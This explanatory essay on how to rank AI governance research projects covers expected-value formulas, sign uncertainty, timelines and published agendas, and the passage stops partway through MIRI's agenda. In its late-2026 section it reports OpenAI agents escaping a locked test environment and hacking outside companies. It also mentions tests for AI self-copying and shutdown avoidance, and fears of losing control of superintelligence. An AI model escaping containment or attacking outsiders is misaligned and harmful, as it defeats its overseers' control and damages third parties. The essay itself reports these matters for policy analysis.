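# Setting priorities for AI governance research: what a ranked agenda might contain and how well the evidence supports it

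## What AI governance researchers do and why they need priorities

AI governance consists of the laws, policies, norms, company rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The term also refers to the research field that studies these arrangements and tries to improve them. In *AI Governance*, an early research agenda from the University of Oxford, Dafoe (2018) distinguished the field from AI safety, which addresses the technical question of how to build AI. Governance researchers work on the surrounding institutions, so that the people who build and use advanced systems have the incentives, time, training and organisational support to do so for everyone's benefit.

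Their output is varied. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from a research organisation founded at Oxford as the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists risk analyses, proposals for regulators, reporting standards and a growing number of requests for advice from companies writing their safety policies and government bodies drafting public ones. In one of the risk analyses, Luca Righetti asked what it would mean for the public if AI systems passed certain tests of biological skill. He supposed that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. On those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he converted into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. (The figures imply an epidemic that kills about 1.4 million people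 on average.) Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimate and arrived at similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

Some governance work is engineering. A regulator cannot enforce a limit on training runs that it cannot detect, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) argues that many barriers to governing AI are partly technical in this way. Legislation has added to the demand for technical tools. *Position* (2024), a paper on the need for technical research and talent in governance, cites a count of AI-related laws across 128 countries that rose from one in 2016 to 28 by 2023.

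### Terms that recur

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In 2026 the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. It interests governance researchers because chips are physical goods, so officials can count them and restrict their sale. Barnard and Robertson reason in *AI governance and strategy*, a list of possible research projects, that if frontier systems depend on access to large amounts of compute, policymakers who track or control it can influence the pace and direction of development. Compute monitoring covers the ways an outsider can learn who holds AI chips, where the chips are and what their owners do with them. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer.

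A standard is a written, agreed specification of how to do or measure something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For example, GovAI's researchers proposed a standard called STREAM for how developers should report their tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. In an audit, someone outside the company checks whether it does what it claims or what a rule requires. The two depend on each other, since an auditor has little to check against without a standard, and a company can claim to follow a standard if nobody checks.

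Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The worry is a feedback loop in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki predicted that within a few years automated AI research would determine the pace of progress, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

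Pacing means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI with a given capability. It can be much milder than a halt. For example, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research on its successors.

### From a research question to reduced harm

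Research can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. Chip tracking, an idea that has already moved some way from research toward practice, illustrates the steps involved. Researchers first ask whether a government can find out where exported AI chips end up. Someone must then turn the answer into a policy design that specifies what information a chip or its owner has to report, to whom and how often, who pays, and what happens when a chip goes missing.

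The next step is adoption, which researchers do not control. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that, at the start of December 2026, American lawmakers were negotiating whether to require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad, as part of a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. If they adopt the requirement, manufacturers, resellers and buyers will still have to comply, and someone will have to catch smugglers.

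Even full compliance would yield only a record of where the chips are. Harm falls only if someone uses that record to prevent a dangerous training run or ensure that it takes place under safeguards. Barnard and Robertson doubt that this last link is strong. They point out that only a handful of laboratories led the field even before training costs rose beyond the reach of fairly large firms, which happened only recently. Something other than compute must have held the rest back, so controlling chips may matter less than its advocates suppose. This objection is persuasive about the past, but less so about the present if costs have since become the main barrier, which Barnard and Robertson accept may have happened.

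An idea can fail at any of these stages. As an illustration, if design, adoption, compliance and the final effect on harm each had an even chance of going well, the idea would reduce harm about one time in sixteen. Researchers rarely know the real odds, especially for the last stages. Barnard and Robertson found many case studies of individual regulatory regimes but no statistical estimate of how much an average federal regulation, or a new agency, lowers accident rates. They concede that such estimates are hard to make because natural experiments are rare.

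### More questions than people

GovAI's research team grew from 11 people to 17 during 2025. In *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, Anderljung and von Knebel (2024) collected 78 open questions for GovAI, or about seven for each of the original 11 team members. Many would take far longer than a few weeks to answer. *Some AI governance research ideas*, which GovAI published in 2021, includes projects that would take a few months and others that could take a doctorate or several years.

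The supply of researchers is growing, and GovAI's three-month fellowship took a record 74 people in 2025, but newcomers need time before they can contribute. Dafoe estimated that they would need several months just to get up to speed. The audience for their research is also limited. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, describes expertise and staffing inside key institutions, especially government bodies, as "uncomfortably scarce". A ministry with two people who understand AI can consider only a limited number of proposals a year, however good they are, and a bill such as the defence act is open to amendment for only a short time. A poorly chosen project therefore takes time that researchers, and the officials who read their work, could have spent on a better one.

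### Lists without rankings

The field's first agendas left this choice to the reader. Dafoe sorted the questions into three clusters. The technical landscape covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what limits it. AI politics covers the conduct of firms, governments and publics, including races between them. AI ideal governance covers the institutions people would create if they could choose freely. In his preface, Dafoe warned readers not to expect strong advice about what to prioritise, and called this "a deliberate choice". He was willing to advise individuals, but he thought the community as a whole had a vast range of work to do and that people should specialise according to their skills, interests and insight.

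That was a reasonable position in 2018. Dafoe described scholarly attention to the subject as negligible, and when almost nobody works on any of the questions, getting people to start matters more than the exact order. GovAI's 2021 list was similarly cautious. It collected ideas from colleagues to help junior researchers decide what to work on, and did not claim that these were "the absolute top priority at current margins".

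By 2023 the literature had grown enough to need a map. The review *Advanced AI governance* sorted it by what each piece of work is for:

- Problem-clarifying work tries to understand the challenge: how AI may develop, who will develop it, and what history or theory suggests about governing it.
- Option-identifying work asks which actors could do something, what levers they hold and how others might influence them.
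- Prescriptive work sets priorities and drafts concrete proposals.

Most of the effort had gone into clarifying the problem, and the review found less organised literature on drafting proposals. This imbalance matters for ranking because proposals must be specific enough to compare. One could roughly estimate the cost and chance of success of a design for a particular inspection scheme, but not of "study international coordination". Much of the field's work is unpublished, however, and the review captured, by its own estimate, at most 70% of the research on many of the questions, and probably less.

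GovAI's 2024 list of 78 research questions, grouped by subject, shows how broad the field had become. It includes questions about shareholder activism, whistleblower protection, compute thresholds, the nationalisation of AI companies and rules for biological design tools.

A list can imply a ranking even when its compilers disclaim one, because they decide what to include and how to describe it. Barnard and Robertson acknowledge that their selection follows what seemed most important to Barnard, who had then been an independent researcher for less than a year. He doubts that international agreements on AI will matter very much, and he is not convinced that people worried about human extinction should give much attention to misuse by terrorists. GovAI, however, set up a team in 2025 to model threats of that kind, so readers who follow one list will spend years on different work from those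 who follow the other.

### The situation in late 2026

Events in July 2026 made the choice more urgent. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that drew 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI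 developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. This strengthened the case for ranking verification highly, meaning methods for checking whether another party is keeping to an agreement. A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to be able to see whether they are slowing down. It cannot tell by counting model releases, because automated research goes on inside a company before anything reaches the public.

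By December the idea had reached Congress as a proposal, and it faced strong opposition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally, but rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Developers had already accepted embedded evaluators in a voluntary White House accord in September. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, and President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying that China might catch up. Others think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic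 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The November elections made some kind of law more likely. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so he puts more hope in measures with support in both parties and in bills that Congress has to pass anyway. The tools for pacing are at an early stage. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as one gauge of progress.

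### Ranking for different ends

People who agree on all these facts can still rank projects differently because they want different things. Many try to rank by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, but they still have to decide what counts as value. Someone who counts lives lost would put biological misuse near the top, based on Righetti's 12,000 expected deaths a year. An epidemic that kills a million people would matter little to someone who counts only threats to humanity's survival, and Barnard's doubts about misuse concern threats of that kind. Dafoe said he concentrated on extreme risks partly because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave them priority, and that this did not necessarily make them the most important risks.

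A researcher concerned above all with rights would start with a different part of Dafoe's agenda, surveillance and repression, and might see chip tracking as another way for governments to watch what people do with computers. An official whose priority is national advantage may favour chip tracking because it helps keep chips out of China. No ranking is neutral between these aims, and people who don't state the aim behind their ranking have usually just assumed one.

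Different aims sometimes lead to the same tool. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, ranks priorities by their benefits to the public and by the need to keep up with China. It proposes that frontier developers commit at least 75% of their compute to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans, which would leave less for building successor models. Evaluators already embedded in the companies would check that they keep this commitment.

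## Ranking projects by expected value

Someone who has decided what counts as good still has to compare projects that differ in how much good they would do, what they cost and how likely they are to succeed. Charitable funders face the same difficulty when they choose between whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war. Some of them use a method that is a useful starting point, but it needs changes before it can rank policy research.

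### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The funder now called Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the method, which scores a problem on its importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives careers advice, turns it into arithmetic. Each factor becomes a ratio:

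- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When these are multiplied together, the percentages cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

In an invented example, solving a problem completely would save 1,000 lives a year, charities spend $20 million on it, and doubling that spending would solve 5% of it. Each 1% of the problem solved would save 10 lives a year. If progress is proportional to spending, each 1% rise in spending solves 0.05% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 5% rise, so it would save 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 lives a year. If charities already spent $200 million, and doubling that would still solve 5% of the problem, the same $1 million would be a 0.5% rise and would save 0.25 lives a year.

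Problems differ so much on these measures that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. Users can then add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems are at least four points apart, a hundredfold difference. It treats a gap of three points, or about thirtyfold, as a close call.

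How someone defines a problem also affects its score. A narrow problem picked for its promise will usually score higher than a broad one, so "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health". Someone who wanted chip tracking to rank highly could compare it with "international cooperation on AI", most of which is harder to act on.

*Against neglectedness* objects to the arithmetic. If nobody has worked on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase, and the problem's tractability is undefined. The essay also objects that the middle terms cancel, so their values don't affect the answer. The division by zero is easy to avoid by asking what a first million dollars would achieve. The cancellation is deliberate, because the ratios are meant to replace one quantity that nobody can estimate with three that people can at least discuss. But the objection shows that neglect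 has no value of its own. A problem may lack researchers because it is hopeless, and 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if other people have stayed away for bad reasons.

### A formula for policy projects

The three ratios are less useful for choosing between two policy projects, because each project's benefit depends on every step from research to compliance. Giving What We Can's *Political change* says that a donor to political advocacy would have to know how much good the policy would do and how much the donation would raise the chance of the policy being adopted, both of which are hard to estimate.

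*Assessing Advocacy*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a way to make such estimates that Redstone Strategy Group worked on with the Hewlett Foundation and others. The framework splits policy change into agenda-setting, adoption and implementation. An assessor scores nine conditions from 1 to 5, including whether a feasible solution exists, whether powerful insiders support it and whether the responsible institution can carry it out. The scores give a likelihood for each stage, and the assessor multiplies the likelihoods of the stages still to come. Multiplying is better than averaging here because strength at one stage cannot always make up for weakness at another, as when a well-designed policy is adopted but no institution can implement it.

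Governance research needs one more stage at the start, since the research itself may fail:

Expected risk reduction per dollar = P(research succeeds) × P(adopted) × P(complied with) × risk reduced ÷ cost

P stands for probability, and each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. For example, the probability of adoption is the chance that a government or company adopts the idea once researchers have shown that it works.

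A project should get credit only for the difference it makes. In Redstone's framework, this difference is the "contribution", the chance of success with the campaign minus the chance without it. When the Hewlett Foundation considered grants to raise one American state's renewable energy requirement, its advisers put the chance of success at about 90% with the grants and the contribution at 50%. By that definition, the state had roughly a 40% chance of raising the requirement without the grants.

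A fairer cost comparison would include what officials spend enforcing a rule and what companies spend obeying it, as well as researchers' salaries. Counting only the salaries makes policy work look like a bargain, because persuading a government to fix a problem is nearly always cheaper than paying for the fix.

### A worked example

The two projects below and all their numbers are invented. Project A would develop a way to verify what AI chips are doing. Project B would write a standard for reporting AI incidents. The risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points.

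| | A: chip-use verification | B: incident-reporting standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $2 million |
| P(research succeeds) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| P(adopted) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| P(complied with) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Risk reduced if every stage succeeds | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| Expected risk reduction | 0.04 points | 0.0192 points |
| Expected risk reduction per $1 million | 0.004 points | 0.0096 points |

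Project A would reduce risk twenty times as much as Project B if everything went well, but B's expected risk reduction per dollar is more than twice A's, because B is cheaper and more likely to get through every stage.

The order depends heavily on politics. If a serious incident raised A's chance of adoption from 0.1 to 0.3, its expected reduction would triple to 0.012 points per $1 million, and A would lead. The two projects are level when A's chance of adoption is 0.24. Few people could say with confidence whether a verification scheme's chance of adoption is 0.2 or 0.3, yet that difference reverses the ranking.

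The ranking should also credit a project only with the increase in adoption it causes. If, with the original figures, successful research raised the chance of adoption from 6% to 10%, A would get credit for only the four added percentage points, and its expected value would fall from 0.004 to 0.0016.

The choice also depends on the funder's budget. A funder with $12 million can pay for both projects and doesn't need to rank them. If it has only $10 million, it can fund A, or fund B and spend the remaining $8 million on something else. On the original figures, A is the better choice unless that $8 million can achieve at least 0.0208 points, or 0.0026 per $1 million. Ranking projects by value per dollar is reliable only when there are enough good projects of every size.

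### When success could do harm

Both projects discussed so far either reduce risk or do nothing. Some policies might increase it, and researchers often don't know which ones. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, called this "sign uncertainty" in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). One of his examples was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Another was faster AI progress, which might make politics more cooperative through economic growth but would leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

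Open Philanthropy used simple numbers to illustrate how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 40 units. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, even though benefit is still twice as likely as harm. The cost per expected unit doubles from $25,000 to $50,000. A funder that backs long shots can tolerate many projects that achieve nothing, but far fewer that cause harm.

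The same thing happens to Project A. Keep its chance of adoption at 0.3, and suppose that when companies comply, 20% of adoptions raise risk by 2 points instead of lowering it. This could happen if verification reassured governments so much that they stopped looking for secret training runs. The average risk reduction under full compliance then falls from 2 points to 1.2, and A's expected value falls from 0.012 to 0.0072 per $1 million, below B's 0.0096. B ranks above A whenever more than 10% of adoptions backfire. If adoption itself caused the harm, whether or not companies complied, A would fall further, to 0.0048.

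In 2021 Muehlhauser, writing in a personal capacity, named three bottlenecks to explain why Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good AI governance grants. First, very few people shared the funder's longtermism, the view that effects on distant generations should weigh heavily in decisions today, and fewer still also had the skills for AI governance. Second, the funder did not know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. An intermediate goal, such as "make chip use verifiable", is more specific than "reduce AI risk" and broader than a single project. With clearer goals, the funder could have paid people to pursue them whether or not they were longtermists. Third, research to clarify the goals was itself hard to define in a way that outsiders could carry out.

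He had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other experienced people in the field, and reported "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because more people had joined the discussion. He did not think a funder needed consensus before acting, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard to resolve with evidence.

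A commenter who had helped governments make long-term decisions disagreed with his diagnosis, arguing that work on intermediate goals was neglected rather than intractable. Other fields that plan decades ahead, such as forestry, have established tools for this work, including scenario planning and tabletop exercises, but the commenter had seen hardly any of these in AI governance. People at several research organisations had said that this kind of policy research was lacking. The commenter had also found it fairly easy to identify goals that seemed safe, such as making sure that people with influence over AI are well equipped to make decisions when the time comes. That goal leads to specific policies, including clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

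Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of such work had been done in private, but that it usually persuaded only readers who already leaned towards its conclusions. Some people objected even to the goal of better-equipped decision makers, in some cases because they doubted it would matter much. His reply only partly weakens the claim of neglect, because outsiders cannot test or build on private work. But it does expose a weakness in the commenter's approach, since goals that nearly everyone considers harmless may also make little difference.

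The funder has since become more willing to choose priorities. Its later account, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* by Berger and Oehlsen, describes wider agreement about the worst risks and the first experimental evidence for some of them. Berger and Oehlsen support work on visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards, and institutions' capacity to respond, and they name particular measures they value, including California's AI safety bill SB 53. They still report substantial disagreement among experts on how policies would affect risk. Part of the answer to Muehlhauser's question therefore came from waiting to see how AI developed, which limits how much of it can be credited to strategy research.

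### When clarifying research beats action

When a funder is unsure whether a project would do more good than harm, it can act on its best guess or first pay someone to improve the guess. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. Information that could not change the decision has no value in this sense.

The earlier example can be used to estimate how much such a study is worth. Suppose that a funder has $10 million, that both kinds of project can absorb any part of it at a constant rate, and that A's chance of adoption is 0.3. This time, the 20% chance of harm reflects uncertainty about whether chip verification helps or backfires in general, which a study could resolve. Without the study, the funder chooses B and expects 0.0096 points per $1 million. With a perfectly reliable study, the funder would choose A in the 80% of cases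 where verification helps and B in the rest. The expected return per $1 million would rise by a fifth, to 0.8 × 0.012 + 0.2 × 0.0096 = 0.01152 points. The study would therefore be worth up to about $1.7 million of the $10 million.

Strategy research is never perfectly reliable. If the study gave the right answer 80% of the time, it would be worth about $650,000. At 70%, it would be worth only about $50,000, because a favourable result would leave so much doubt that A's expected value would barely exceed B's. This may help to explain Muehlhauser's experience. Research that shifts opinion a little on a large question can be sound and still not change what anyone funds. Clarifying research is most likely to be worth more than action when a lot of money depends on the answer, the leading options are close, and a study can produce strong evidence before the decision is due, which is difficult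 for most of the field's broadest questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to identify which questions about AI risk are most worth answering. Between May 2022 and October 2023, it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) about what would change their minds, and drew 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would alter their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The institute compared its questions due for an answer by 2030 with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and found its own nine times more informative on average. This suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which questions are useful, though the panel was small and the measure captures how much forecasters expect to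 change their minds, which may differ from how much they should.

For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. One question that mattered to both sides was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Tests of this kind have a high value of information because they could change the minds of people who now support opposite policies. Forecasters call questions like the one about METR cruxes, and *CruxBench* (2026) proposes a benchmark of how well AI systems find them. One of its examples breaks the question of whether the United States will enter a recession into smaller questions, including whether investment in AI data centres will plateau.

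### What research leaves behind

Under the formula, a project has value only if someone adopts its findings. Dafoe, who chose not to set priorities in his 2018 agenda, thought this missed most of the benefit of research. In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed an "asset-decision model", in which research creates assets that later help someone, such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state, make an important decision well. These assets include technical solutions, competent advisers, and the advisers' credibility and connections with people in power.

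Dafoe contrasted two ways of valuing research. On the product model, a project's value lies in the answer it produces, as with a vaccine trial. On the field-building model, most of its value comes from training researchers, bringing in other kinds of expertise, and giving thoughtful people authority. He estimated that in AI governance about 80% of the value came from assets other than the research product. He thought the research product accounted for a larger share in technical AI safety, but still less than half.

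Dafoe's example was the international control of nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others foresee that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to agree on controls in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that nobody could have planned for, such as quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the negotiators. Dafoe concluded that a plan for controlling AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", but that people who had practised making such plans would be valuable.

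Counting these other assets could change a ranking, because projects don't all produce them in the same proportion to their findings. Some train more people than others. On the original figures, A would equal B if A's other assets were worth 1.4 times as much as its findings and B had none. Dafoe's 80% implies that other assets are worth four times as much as findings. However, he gave no data for the estimate, and an allowance this large and vague could justify almost any project that employs junior researchers. He also thought that most people should still concentrate on producing good research, since that is how they build expertise and authority.

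The Nunn-Lugar Act, which Muehlhauser described in a 2020 account, required both a report that gave senators a reason to act and someone who could help turn it into law. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations paid for a task force on the security of its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the task force's report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on it and then stayed to help their staff draft the legislation. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

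Dafoe acknowledged that the product model fits better once a problem is clear and urgent and needs a written solution. Parts of AI governance had reached that point by late 2026. A congressional committee negotiating over chip tracking needs workable text before its bill passes, and a researcher who finishes training two years later would be too late to write it.

### How soon advanced AI arrives

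Projects take different lengths of time to have an effect. A reporting standard might be in use within a year. A doctorate begun in 2027 would finish around 2031, and the graduate would need longer still to gain influence. If the most important decisions about AI come before a project has an effect, the project loses most of its value.

Forecasts of advanced AI made in 2026 differ by decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%, The Decoder reported in May. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives before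 2100. Part of the spread comes from definitions, since the panel's test is more demanding than Clark's. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

This effect can change a ranking. Suppose A has its higher adoption chance of 0.3 and no risk of harm, but takes six years to come into force and helps only if it does so before advanced AI arrives. An even chance of arrival by late 2032 then halves A's value from 0.012 to 0.006 points per $1 million, which puts it behind B, which takes one year and loses much less. On Clark's figures, A's value falls below 0.0048. If the chance of arrival within six years were only 10%, A's value would be 0.0108, and A would stay ahead of B unless B lost nothing and gained elsewhere.

 

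The earlier advanced AI arrives, therefore, the stronger the case for working on reporting rules, company commitments and amendments to bills that Congress must pass soon, rather than on training and institutions. In 2021, Muehlhauser gave advice suited to a longer wait. Because nobody knew which goals to pursue, he suggested that people spend years building credibility in government or industry so that they could help during an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which the most important decisions would be made. He thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Someone who believes it has now begun then has reason to use the credibility they already have.

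Timelines also affect the other terms of the formula. Visible progress and public incidents can make politicians more willing to adopt a measure, as the events of July 2026 did for pacing. An open policy window is one of Redstone's nine conditions, and a project that is ready when the window opens has a better chance than it does in an average year. Researchers therefore have a reason to prepare some slow projects even if they expect AI soon.

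### How far to trust the numbers

All the inputs to a figure such as 0.0096 are guesses, so it is less precise than it looks. In the worked example, B originally leads A by a factor of 2.4, which is far too small to count by the standard 80,000 Hours applies to whole problems. Stanford Social Innovation Review similarly cautions that Redstone's estimates generally have large margins of error and are most useful when the differences between campaigns are striking.

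Multiplying the factors compounds their errors. If each of A's four factors could be twice or half its stated value, the result could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the original estimate to sixteen times it. Ranges show this uncertainty better than single figures do, and they can still support a decision. If the four errors are independent and each is typically a factor of two, they partly offset one another, and the result is typically off by a factor of about four. With the same uncertainty about B, a simple model gives B about a two-in-three chance of being the better project, which is only a weak reason to prefer it. But the errors may not be independent, since someone who is too hopeful about politics will probably overestimate both adoption and compliance.

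Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, whom the article discusses, argue that policymaking is too chaotic for such methods and that funders should judge advocates instead of campaigns. Redstone's answer draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition only in fairly regular settings and with long practice. A chess player has both, but someone who has worked on three AI bills does not and may give too much weight to whatever won the last one. Simple formulas at least make people consider the same factors each time. This is a better argument against relying on intuition about campaigns than against judging advocates, because a funder can check an advocate's record more easily than the odds of a campaign that has not begun. The two approaches can also be combined, because the advocate's skill is one of the nine conditions.

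Explicit estimates also tend to favour whatever is easy to measure. Righetti could estimate deaths from AI-assisted epidemics because past epidemics have death tolls and a lone attacker is a definite cause. This is harder for what Dafoe calls structural risks, where a technology causes harm by changing incentives and no single person is clearly at fault. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change, and nobody could have given credible odds for these when it was new. A funder who ranks only projects with good estimates will give less to work on structural risks, however large those risks are. Using wide ranges does not remove this bias, because some projects have no estimate at all. As a precaution, the funder could reserve part of the budget for these projects and judge them on the arguments for funding them.

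Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a policymakers' framework for responding to AI, favours deliberation over technical analysis in these conditions, with wide participation and open debate about effects on society. Deliberation is better than a formula at settling whose aims should count. Participants must still divide a limited budget, though, and they can use rough numbers to find out whether they disagree about values, politics or the technology.

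Another reply is to avoid relying on a single view of the world. Dafoe described three perspectives on advanced AI: a few superintelligent agents, a large ecology of different systems, or a general purpose technology like electricity. Each implies different research priorities, and he argued for a broad portfolio because he did not know which would prove most important. If a funder averaged the three into one estimate, the perspective with the highest stakes would determine almost all of the result. Open Philanthropy uses the term "worldview diversification" for dividing resources among views that it finds plausible. Berger and Oehlsen describe a similar practice in its choice of grantees, which included one group that found AI could help untrained people develop new pathogens and another that found current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Someone must still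 use judgement to decide which views are plausible and how much money each receives.

A third approach favours low-regret measures, which cost little or bring benefits even if the feared risk never appears. Regret here is how much less a choice achieved than the best choice would have. In the earlier case, where chip verification either helps in general or backfires in general, A yields 0.012 or −0.012 points per $1 million and B yields 0.0096 either way. The regret from choosing B is therefore at most 0.0024 points per $1 million, while the regret from choosing A could be 0.0216, nine times as much. Cautious funders can choose B without agreeing on the odds that verification helps. Incident reports would also help companies fix ordinary faults, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

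Analysts have developed this kind of reasoning into formal methods. Robust decision making, for example, is a way to find options that perform acceptably across many possible futures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a British case study that applied it to state support for nuclear programmes.

The drawback of low-regret rules is that they favour measures with small effects. Even if B succeeds at every stage, it removes only 0.1 points of risk, a twentieth of what A removes if it succeeds. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is several percent cannot expect projects like B alone to reduce it much. They have reason to fund the cheap, safe measures first and then, before any government adopts chip verification, to fund research on whether it would backfire.

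## What published agendas recommend

Researchers published several lists of AI governance priorities in 2025 and 2026. They reasoned from their view of the danger to recommendations, without calculating expected values, so the lists depend heavily on who wrote them, for whom, and how they decided what to include.

### Low-regret measures for American policymakers

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, stated its selection rule most clearly. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* in response to the open letter in which developers' employees asked for tools to pace automated AI research. They found some evidence that companies are getting closer to automating their research, but much less evidence about what would follow. Anthropic's tests of its own recent models suggested that progress had sped up, while Epoch AI,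 an independent research organisation, saw no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

Because of this uncertainty, they looked for low-regret measures, and proposed five criteria that any measure should meet:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely.
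- It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create regulatory powers that someone is likely to misuse.

The result was 23 recommendations in seven areas: transparency (two), government expertise (three), guidelines for managing risk (one), verification (six), resilience (two), the American lead over China (seven), and diplomacy (two). Fist and colleagues used the criteria to choose the recommendations, but do not say which should come first.

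They also defined "pacing" more precisely. Officials and companies would agree in advance on thresholds at which automated research becomes too risky. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and compute from that research to safety work, defences or new applications. AI could still improve much faster than it does now.

Some of the 23 measures meet the criteria easily. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a dangerous virus whether or not AI helped the buyer. A data centre built to demonstrate verification methods is a less obvious case, since it would be of limited use without an agreement to verify. Fist and colleagues suggest that companies could also use the methods to prove to one another that they had kept dangerous virology data out of training.

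Measures to extend the American lead are the hardest to call low-regret. New power stations would be useful even if AI proved harmless, but they would also supply the data centres in which developers automate research. Tighter controls on chip exports might make China less willing to negotiate. Fist and colleagues expect the opposite. They estimate the lead at about eight months and think policy could extend it to more than two years at best, which would give the United States leverage in talks and time to manage risks. Whether these measures are low-regret therefore depends on how China would react, which is disputed.

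### Planning for a halt or a slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, starts from a much darker forecast. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that if developers soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every strategically important activity, humanity will by default lose control of it and probably die out. Writing for American national security officials and governance researchers, they collected about 400 research questions and arranged most of them under four ways the world might respond:

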